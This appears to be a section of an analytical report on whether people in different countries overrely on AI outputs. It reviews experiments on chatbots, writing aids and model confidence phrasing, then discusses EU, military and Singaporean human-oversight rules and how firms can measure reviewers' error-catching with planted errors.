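The AI in the aircraft task gave a one-line verdict, but most people now use AI through chatbots built on language models, to talk, get advice and write. These uses are harder to compare across countries because a chatbot answers in the user's language, and its answers may be more accurate, polite or confidently worded in one language than in another. If people in Japan follow a chatbot's advice more often than people in the United States, the reason could be the users, the chatbot or both.

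### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 3,500 people in total, that tested the common fear that people everywhere will trust a chatbot too much if it seems human. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. They then rated it from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike).

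The countries fell into two clusters. Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil averaged 3.98, while the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea averaged 3.29. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, and the split is between emerging and advanced economies, as it is for trust in the 47-country survey. It could have some of the same causes, including a habit of choosing the upper end of a scale. The ratings also seem to overstate what people believe. Three quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) or how fast the chatbot replied (23%).

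The second experiment tested four versions of a chatbot that differed in how humanlike they were. It had 400 participants in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil), and each person used one version. Some versions had a human icon, a name, informal language and an uneven reply speed. Some were warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. The most humanlike version had all of these features, and the least humanlike had none. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

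Afterwards they rated their trust and played a game. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot determined how many to send back.

Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the least humanlike one and sent it a quarter of a standard deviation more messages. They entrusted almost the same number of points to both, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2. Stated trust wasn't significantly higher for the most humanlike version either.

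Results for individual countries varied more. In Brazil, humanlike design raised stated trust and engagement and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with the human icon and informal style but no added warmth lowered stated trust and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a design that builds trust in one country may undermine it in another.

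The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three humanlike versions against the least humanlike one on six outcomes in six countries. About five would look statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Each comparison has about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. They call the country results exploratory.

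The Japanese result is also hard to interpret, because participants in Japan, India and Egypt didn't find the version designed to be most humanlike significantly more humanlike. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users notice inauthenticity more quickly because they are familiar with humanlike machines. GPT-4o's chatty Japanese may also just have been more awkward than its chatty Portuguese.

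On average, humanlike design made people talk more without making them more trusting, which counts against the idea that it raises trust everywhere. This doesn't settle whether it raises overreliance, because the chatbot never told anyone anything that they could wrongly act on. The researchers told participants that it wanted to maximize its own points, and a player who wants only that would return nothing in a one-round game. People who sent it points were betting that it would return some anyway, and whether they sent too many depends on how much it gave back. Four minutes of talk about food also can't show what happens after months of companionship, or when someone asks a medical or financial question. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who did the work at Google, argue against blanket restrictions on humanlike design. Their results support that for casual conversation, and they acknowledge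 that high-stakes uses may differ.

### Advice from a less trusted adviser

People's stated trust in a chatbot doesn't always match how much its advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries who received moral advice from an AI or a human. They generally trusted the human more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (judging an action by its overall consequences). Yet they tended to move their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (appealing to duties and rules).

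These two findings are compatible, because someone can trust an AI less than a human and still trust it enough to be swayed by it. A low trust score therefore doesn't show that people are protected from AI influence. AI advice could still change minds in a country whose people say they prefer human advisers.

The study can't show that anyone was wrong to change their mind, because moral dilemmas of this kind have no agreed answer. People may also shift toward advice that appeals to duties because they find such reasons persuasive, whoever gives them. And a tendency found across 12 countries combined could be strong in some and absent in others.

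According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a smaller comparison, participants in India had more confidence in the abilities of human experts, while participants in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, had more confidence in those of AI advisers. Despite this difference in trust, neither group showed much preference for relying on one kind of adviser over the other.

The Indian result can be consistent with the 47-country survey, in which India ranked second in willingness to trust AI, because the survey asked only about AI and people can think highly of AI but even more highly of human experts. Indian participants were also more willing than OECD participants to hold the AI, its programmer and its producer responsible for the outcome. They took about as much responsibility themselves as the OECD participants did, which is some evidence against the idea that people who can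 blame the manufacturer feel less need to check.

### How much AI text writers keep

Writing tools seem to offer a more direct measure of reliance, since researchers can count how much of the AI's text ends up in the final document. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three awkward emails to a boss in their own language: a request for a favor, a disagreement and a refusal to do a task. Participants wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could request an AI draft and then edit or ignore it.

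One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic, a style researchers call high-context and associate with Japan. Everyone given the same scenario and style saw the same draft in translation, so the AI's behavior didn't vary between countries.

When the AI draft was apologetic, its text made up 90% of Japanese participants' final emails and 94% of Americans'. When the draft was direct, the figures were 87% and 95%. This analysis includes only people who requested both drafts, 97% of the Japanese and 64% of the Americans, so it leaves out Americans who didn't want an AI to write to their boss. The higher American figures therefore may not mean that Americans rely on AI drafts more.

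It is possible to put them back in roughly. Of the 139 Americans, 89 requested both drafts, about 25 requested one, and the rest requested none. If those who requested one draft kept as much of it as the others did, AI text made up 94% of one of their two emails, or 47% on average. The share of AI text across all the Americans' emails was then

(89 × 94% + 25 × 47%) ÷ 139 ≈ 69%

For the Japanese, the same calculation gives about 86%. The ranking reverses once the people who declined the drafts count too.

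To explain why so many more Japanese participants asked for drafts, Sakai and colleagues cite a survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 28% of Japanese people. But Japan's low willingness to trust AI in the 47-country survey would have predicted the opposite. Because the two surveys support opposite predictions, one of them would have fit the result whichever country's participants asked for more drafts. Japanese participants may also have pressed the button because they thought the researchers expected them to.

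*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for leave. A random group in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. In these groups, AI text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. The Indians also accepted a larger share of the suggestions (25% compared with 19%).

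This is the order that national attitudes would predict, but the experiment didn't measure attitudes, and there are simpler explanations. English is not a native language for most Indians, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that non-native speakers find such suggestions more appealing. Every participant received $2, which buys more in India and may have given people there more reason to finish quickly. The acceptance rate also depends on how people type. More than two thirds of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing, probably without considering them.

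The difference in AI text is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated each person's four pieces as if four people had written them. Only 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions. If each of them wrote all four pieces in the same way, the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions in 63.5% of pieces, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They tested this difference on 100 random resamples of their data, but with enough resamples almost any difference looks significant. With only 144 Indian pieces and 116 American ones, the margin of error is far larger than 4 points. Indians also accepted more suggestions per piece, which gave them more chances to modify at least one.

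### Why keeping text is not in itself overreliance

Most of the text in these drafts wasn't wrong, so keeping it wasn't overreliance. If a draft is as good as what the writer would have produced, keeping all of it saves time without making the text worse.

The share of text kept is also a poor measure of how carefully someone read the draft. Suppose a 150-word draft contains one wrong date. A careful writer who corrects only the date keeps 149 of the 150 words, or 99%. A careless writer who misses the date but adds a 15-word opening ends up with 150 draft words out of 165, or 91%, and so appears to rely on the AI less.

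Style is a more plausible source of error, because a blunt email to a Japanese boss can be a real mistake. Sakai and colleagues counted markers of high-context style, such as apologies and very polite requests, per 100 words. Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers with the direct draft than in the email they had written unaided, and 0.2 more with the apologetic draft. Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft and 0.5 fewer with the direct one. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture.

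Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern even if both drafts had equal influence. Imagine a writer who normally uses 6 markers per 100 words and keeps 90% of any draft. A draft with 6.3 markers and another with 2 would lead to

0.9 × 6.3 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.3

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4

The writer treated both drafts the same way. The second email is much further from the writer's usual style only because its draft was too.

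The Japanese participants resisted the direct draft a little, keeping 3.5 percentage points less of it than of the apologetic one, while the Americans kept almost the same share of both. The gap in style between the two AI-assisted emails was also smaller for the Japanese (3.9 markers, compared with 5.4). This suggests that they made their few edits where tone mattered, though translating their emails into English for scoring may also have narrowed the gap. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the Japanese edited more because an insufficiently polite email is riskier in Japan. If so, they were somewhat better than the Americans at telling a suitable draft from an unsuitable one.

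The suggestions in the Indian experiment could also be wrong about a participant's own preferences. GPT-4o often proposed pizza or sushi as the favorite food and Christmas as the favorite festival, and Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians who saw suggestions shifted toward Western choices. A person who prefers Diwali but accepts "Christmas" has followed a wrong output. To count such cases, researchers would have to ask people for their favorites before showing them suggestions.

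### The same person in two languages

Both writing experiments limited how much the AI's behavior could differ between countries, either by fixing the drafts or by having everyone write in English. In ordinary chatbot use, it may differ more. Sakai and colleagues found that three current models wrote in a more high-context style when prompted in Japanese than in English. Language can also change how certain a model sounds, which is more directly relevant to whether people check its answers.

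Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied the models and the users separately. First they had GPT-4o and two smaller models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and add a phrase expressing a level of certainty to each answer. Native or advanced speakers rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases. GPT-4o used a weak phrase in 59% of its Japanese answers, and a strong one in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English answers. These differences roughly match how people use the languages.

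The researchers then recruited three groups of 45 bilinguals, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each of their two languages, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". For each question, they chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. Because the same people worked in both languages, a difference between languages is unlikely to come from a lasting attitude toward machines.

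People relied on the AI more when it expressed certainty in Japanese than in English, whether that certainty was strong, moderate or weak. German speakers relied less on phrases expressing strong certainty in German than in English, and French speakers reacted about the same to French and English phrases.

Rathi and colleagues estimated what they call overreliance risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong phrases by how often the model was wrong when it used one. The last two rows of the table show the effect of each factor separately, changing one while keeping the other at its English value.

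| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users rely on a strong phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Model is wrong when it uses one | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| *Risk if only the users differed* | 7.5% | 6.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| *Risk if only the model differed* | 7.5% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

More of the extra risk in Japanese comes from the model than from the users. In French and German, all of the extra risk comes from the model, because users were less willing to rely on a confident answer than users in English. A survey of how often people end up with confident wrong answers would make French and German speakers look more gullible than English speakers, even though the model causes the difference by making more confident mistakes in their languages.

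Even the row for users mixes the effect of language with differences between the groups. The English figure of 66% is an average over all three groups of bilinguals. If the French speakers reacted about the same in both languages, they relied on strong English phrases only about 55% of the time, and the other two groups must have averaged about 72%. The effect of switching to Japanese may therefore be closer to 7 points than to 13. On the same assumption, the groups differed by some 17 points in English, where they saw the same kinds of phrases from the same model. That would be a difference between users with the model's behavior held constant, though with 45 volunteers per group it is weak evidence about nations.

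The model's error rates in different languages aren't quite comparable either. GPT-4o added a phrase as instructed to 77% of its Japanese answers but 29% of its English ones, and the researchers dropped the answers without one. If GPT-4o tended to add phrases when the English questions were easier, its confident English answers would look more reliable than they are.

Rathi and colleagues argue that the model's frequent hedging doesn't protect Japanese users because they discount the hedges. The table can't show this, because it covers only answers with strong phrases. In 100 answers of all kinds, an English user would rely on about 3 confident errors (42% × 7.5%). A Japanese user would rely on fewer if less than about 27% of the model's Japanese answers contained strong phrases. But the Japanese user might still accept more of the hedged errors, so a full comparison has to count both kinds.

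Hedges may also differ in strength between languages. The most common phrases that raters classed as weak included "It could be" and "It might be" in English, and the equivalent of "I think it is" in Japanese. French raters classed "I think it is" as moderate. Users who rely on an answer hedged in Japanese may be responding sensibly to a phrase that conveys less doubt than the label "weak" implies. Translated questionnaires have the same problem.

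Whether a reliance rate of 79% is too high depends on the stakes. If one confident answer in seven is wrong, looking everything up is worthwhile only when a mistake is more than about seven times as bad as the trouble of a search. The models date from 2024, and more accurate ones would lower the risk in every language.

### Which of these studies could detect overreliance

| Study | Measure of reliance | Did the researchers know when the output was wrong? |
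|---|---|---|
| Humanlike chatbots | Points sent to the chatbot | No, there was no answer to follow |
| Moral advice | Change in moral judgment | No, there was no agreed right answer |
| Email drafts | Share of the email taken from the draft | No, they didn't score errors in the drafts |
| Writing suggestions | Share of the text taken from suggestions | No, they didn't ask for the writers' real preferences first |
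| Phrases of certainty | Choosing to use an answer after seeing its opening words | Only on average, and for other questions |

Unlike the drone and aircraft experiments, none of these studies observed people following a particular answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. The bilingual study comes closest, but it calculates overreliance risk by multiplying how often people were willing to accept geography answers they hadn't seen by how often a model got exam questions wrong. The result is accurate only if the model errs about as often on the geography questions.

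A better test would show people in several countries the same complete answers, some of them wrong, with phrases that speakers of each language had matched for certainty. Bilingual participants could read half the answers in each language. If people from one country accepted more wrong answers in both languages, the difference would come from the users, but if everyone accepted more in one language, it would come from the language.

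The email experiment may contain a small test of this kind. Its two drafts of the favor request ask for different days off for the same Saturday wedding, one from Wednesday to Friday and the other from Thursday evening to Sunday. Unless the instructions left the days open, at least one draft was wrong, and the submitted emails would show who corrected it. Only about 30 people in each country saw each draft, so the emails could show whether people catch such errors at all, but probably not whether Japanese or American employees catch more.

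## Human oversight rules, and whether to vary them by country

A company that uses one AI system in several countries has to decide how its staff will check the output, even though researchers haven't settled how much nations differ. Official rules give it wide discretion. Several now warn organizations about automation bias, but they don't specify how many of the machine's errors people have to catch.

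### The EU's AI Act

The oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

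- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because a reviewer who understands it can still approve a wrong credit score. Article 14 sets no limit on how often that may happen. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

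A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most obvious uses of the technology.

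How much a second person helps depends on whether they really check separately. If two people each miss 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose the second person sees that a colleague has accepted a match and half the time just agrees. The share of false matches that get through is then

0.30 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 19.5%

or about twice as many.

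None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

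The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Rules for armed forces and AI agents

States that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* have made a similar commitment for military AI. They agree that they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to mitigate automation bias. The declaration isn't binding. The US State Department called the version it presented in February 2023 a series of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*.

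Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a person supervise a machine can create a false sense of security. Good oversight can't just mean overriding the machine more often, because intervening can make things worse. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer is more reliable than they are and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch closely.

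Singapore's guidance is more practical. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments or deleting files. It advises organizations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit the people giving approval. Its suggested warning signs include reviewers who rarely reject or change an agent's proposals and reviewers who respond very quickly.

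Both signs are easy to record but hard to interpret. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 50. A careless reviewer who rejects 50 at random also has an override rate of 5%, but catches only two or three of the errors on average (50 × 5% = 2.5). The organization can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which actions were wrong.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the digital ministry, defines automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. On that definition, the risk comes from the system's record as well as the user. In any country, a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for a month may stop looking for one.

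### Whether the rules mention users' culture

Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and "context of use". That phrase might be broad enough to include local working habits, but the article doesn't mention them. *Article 9* is more specific about users. It requires providers to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect users to have, and the likely context of use, but it doesn't list culture or nationality. *Recital 27*, part of the law's introductory explanation, mentions "cultural diversity" as an aspect of fairness, not as something that affects how well people check a machine.

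The military declaration calls for "context-informed judgments" and doesn't mention culture either. Singapore's framework for agents advises organizations to cater to users' different needs, but it divides users by whether they interact with an agent or build one into their work.

An older Singaporean framework for AI in general, PDPC (2020), may come closest. It apparently advises organizations that operate in several countries to consider social norms and values when deciding how much to involve humans. This advice seems to be about which automated decisions a society will accept, not whether local staff notice errors.

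The EU rules allow for differences in language. Recital 72, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for instructions in a language that the organizations using the system can easily understand, with each member state deciding which language qualifies.

### The same oversight everywhere

The evidence on attitudes gives little reason to vary the amount of checking by country. By the earlier estimate, the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies would lead people in the more trusting countries to follow only about 1 to 1.5 percentage points more of a machine's wrong outputs, and no company could adjust its procedures that finely. Uniform rules are also easier to explain and audit, and they give job applicants in different countries the same formal protection.

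But the same procedure can work differently in different places. If reviewers have to raise objections in a meeting run by the manager who bought the system, that may work well in an office where staff routinely argue with managers. Where contradicting a manager can damage a career, reviewers may notice just as many errors but report fewer. A manual available only in English would cause a similar problem. Uniform rules can also be weak everywhere, for example if every office only has to confirm that its staff have read a page about automation bias.

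### Oversight adapted to national attitudes

A company opening an office abroad has to write instructions, plan training and decide how staff will report problems before it has any record of how they perform. Knowledge of the country can help with these decisions, and the company would be foolish to ignore it.

Language is the clearest case. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, bilingual people relied more on an AI's confident phrases in Japanese than in English. Even an accurate translation can change how readily people accept an answer, so a company should test its warnings separately in each language.

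Training may also need to differ. The Turkish students in the drone-control experiment accepted about three times as many of the path planner's suggestions when the map showed the danger that prompted them. If new staff in one office have less practice with similar software, they may need more time with the system before anyone relies on them to catch its errors.

Norms about contradicting a superior also matter. The trainee captain on Asiana flight 214 told investigators that the decision to abandon a landing belonged to the higher-ranking person. Where staff share that view, a company could let reviewers reject an output privately, or have the junior reviewer record a verdict before seeing the senior reviewer's. It could also require the same written explanation for approving an output as for rejecting it, because requiring one only for rejections discourages people from contradicting the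 system.

These are good reasons to adapt *how* people check, but none depends on how warmly a population speaks about AI. A trust survey wouldn't show that a translated warning sounds too mild or that junior staff are afraid to object.

National attitudes are a poor basis for deciding *how much* people should check. Suppose two countries differ in attitude by half a standard deviation, and attitudes in each follow a bell curve with the same spread. A random person from the more enthusiastic country will be more enthusiastic than a random person from the other only 64% of the time. For reliance, where the earlier calculation reduced the gap to a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure is 53%, close to chance. Assigning extra supervision by nationality would therefore insult many careful people, and many careless people would escape it. It would also be hard to do for a team whose members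 grew up in different countries.

The greater danger is that a company relaxes checks where people say they are skeptical. Suppose attitudes have the expected effect, and a reviewer in an enthusiastic country misses 42.5% of errors while one in a skeptical country misses 40%. With two independent reviewers, the office in the enthusiastic country misses 18% (0.425 × 0.425). If the company decides that skeptics need only one reviewer, the office in the skeptical country misses 40%, more than twice as many. Skeptical reviewers may not have even the 2.5-point advantage assumed here. In the drone experiment, the least trusting group checked the target finder least.

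Attitudes also change quickly. Surveyed willingness to rely on AI fell by half in Japan between 2022 and 2024. A rule tied to that survey would have relaxed oversight there, even though nobody had measured whether Japanese staff were checking AI output more.

### Oversight adapted to measured conduct

Under the third policy, every team starts with the same fairly strict procedure, which is then adjusted based on how many known errors the team misses. This doesn't require knowing why offices differ. A team in an enthusiastic country can have fewer checks if it catches nearly everything, and a team of self-described skeptics gets more help if it misses half the errors.

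Regulators may eventually expect something like this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the EU rules, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive measurements of whether oversight works. Measurement is needed to establish whether people press an override button at the right times, because a checklist can only establish that the button exists. Kahn thinks armed forces could lead because testing, training and doctrine let them control how their members use a system.

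These tests are hard for a small clinic, such as one with three radiologists, to run because someone has to prepare realistic errors, keep them out of real decisions and analyze the results. Staff may also change their behavior once they know about the tests. They could become suspicious of everything and reject good outputs, or learn to recognize the artificial errors while missing real ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so a test with many errors may make a team look more alert than it is on an ordinary day. Employees may reasonably object to hidden tests that could affect their pay. And a score based on a few errors is mostly luck, so a manager who relies on it could replace a stereotype about a country with one about an office.

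### Two offices and 40 planted errors

Suppose a lender's offices in two countries, J and K, review recommendations from the same AI system. The lender tests both offices on the same 200 old loan applications, for which it has established the right decision. The AI's recommendation is right in 160 of them, and the lender has replaced it with a wrong one in the other 40. Staff know that such tests take place, but not which applications are tests.

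Office J approves 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations, a miss rate of 30%. Office K approves 18, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 18% to 45% for J and 31% to 60% for K. The uncertainty in the 15-point gap is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.21

or 21 points either way. Office K could be 36 points worse than J or 6 points better.

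To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 45%, the number of planted errors that each office needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

| Planted errors per office | Uncertainty in the 15-point gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±30 points | 16% |
| 40 | ±21 points | 28% |
| 80 | ±15 points | 50% |
| 160 | ±10 points | 79% |

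The company can't put 160 errors among 200 cases, because the system would be wrong four times out of five and everyone would notice. It could run four rounds with 40 errors each. Comparing the offices error by error would reduce the number needed, since some errors are hard for everybody to catch. If the two offices' misses correlate at 0.3, about 110 errors are enough.

These numbers apply only to the people who took the test. If the company wants to know whether K's future staff will also miss more errors, it needs enough reviewers as well as errors. Suppose that each reviewer sees 20 planted errors and that a tenth of the variation in misses comes from lasting differences between reviewers. Each office then needs about 460 planted errors instead of 160, spread over 23 reviewers. Even a test of that size would not show whether the two countries differ, because it compares only one office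 from each.

Ranking many offices is even riskier. If 20 offices all have a true miss rate of 35% and each faces 40 errors, the worst office will miss about 49% by chance alone. A manager who looked only at that office might easily blame its country.

### What the manager should change

The manager can act without first proving that K is worse than J. Suppose the company had decided beforehand that reviewers should miss no more than 20% of errors. Office K's whole interval lies above that limit, so K needs to improve regardless of J's results. Office J probably needs to improve too, but its interval just includes 20%, so another round of testing would be useful.

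How often each office rejects the 160 right recommendations helps show what kind of problem K has. If K rejects 2% and J rejects 10%, K's staff are probably more inclined to approve everything. If both offices reject 10%, K's staff are worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and urging them to be more skeptical would mainly make them reject more good applications. The company should also ask reviewers about the errors they missed and check which files they opened.

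| What happened with the missed errors | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approved them without opening the application | Give each reviewer fewer cases, and require a look at the file before approval |
| Reviewers read the application but didn't see the problem | Train them on that type of error, or display the relevant facts more clearly |
| Reviewers saw the problem but approved anyway | Let them object privately, and make clear that they have the authority to reject |

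An office where junior staff are afraid to object would show up in the last row, whatever country it is in.

A second reviewer is the obvious temporary fix, and the company can estimate how much staff time it would take. If the system is wrong in 5% of real cases, K's reviewers will let through about 22 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 cases. An independent second reviewer of the same ability would catch about 12 of those 22. If each extra check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take 83 hours, or about seven hours per error caught. The second review is worthwhile if preventing a wrong loan decision is worth more than seven hours of staff time.

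### What is known to lower overreliance

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend training, better design and better procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defense. Accidents can reveal what people misunderstood, but not how much training would have helped. Results for West Point cadets and for employees with AI training point in opposite directions, and neither gives a reliable effect size because nobody assigned the training at random. If a course included planted errors, a company could at least measure the course's effect, and reviewers would get feedback they rarely get at work.

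Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's, a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. It doesn't eliminate overreliance. Everyone in the nine-country aircraft task decided first, and the cadets' comparison group still gave up roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much deciding first helped in any of the nine countries.

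If a case takes ten minutes unaided and five with the AI's recommendation, making reviewers decide before they see the recommendation uses up all the time the AI was supposed to save. A company could require this for one case in ten, which would take much less time and still let it measure how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the recommendation.

A good display of uncertainty shows people which outputs to check. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 200 outputs as uncertain, including 34 of the errors. A reviewer who checks only the marked outputs does a fifth of the work and can catch at most 68% of the errors. The reviewer will miss the other 16, and the display may make people more confident in those incorrect outputs.

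In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, participants were more likely to follow the AI's overall advice when they could see that its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. This display backfired, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Seeing the verdicts disagree didn't change participants' decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The participants came from Germany and Austria, neighbors that share a language, so the study offers little guidance about other countries.

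**Workload limits.** Reviewers can't check carefully without enough time. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer with an eight-hour day can do 96. Given 200 cases, the reviewer has to wave through the other 104. Even if careful checks catch 90% of errors, the reviewer will miss

1 − 0.48 × 0.90 = 57%

of them overall. Cutting the load to 96 would reduce that to 10%, but the company would need about twice as many reviewers. This assumes that people keep checking carefully all day, which is optimistic.

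Another way to reduce the load is to have the AI give advice less often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group always received AI advice, while the other received none on some randomly chosen decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they got when the AI sometimes gave none, apparently because weighing constant advice had been tiring. Those who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

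All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people would also notice bad advice more often. It shows that one design can have opposite effects on different people in the same office, which is another reason to measure teams instead of guessing from their nationality.

Testing whether a remedy works equally well in two countries takes far more data than testing whether it works at all. Suppose that deciding first lowers the miss rate from 45% to 30% in one country but only from 45% to 40% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 740 decisions on wrong outputs in each of four groups (with and without the remedy in each country). They would need more decisions if each person made several.
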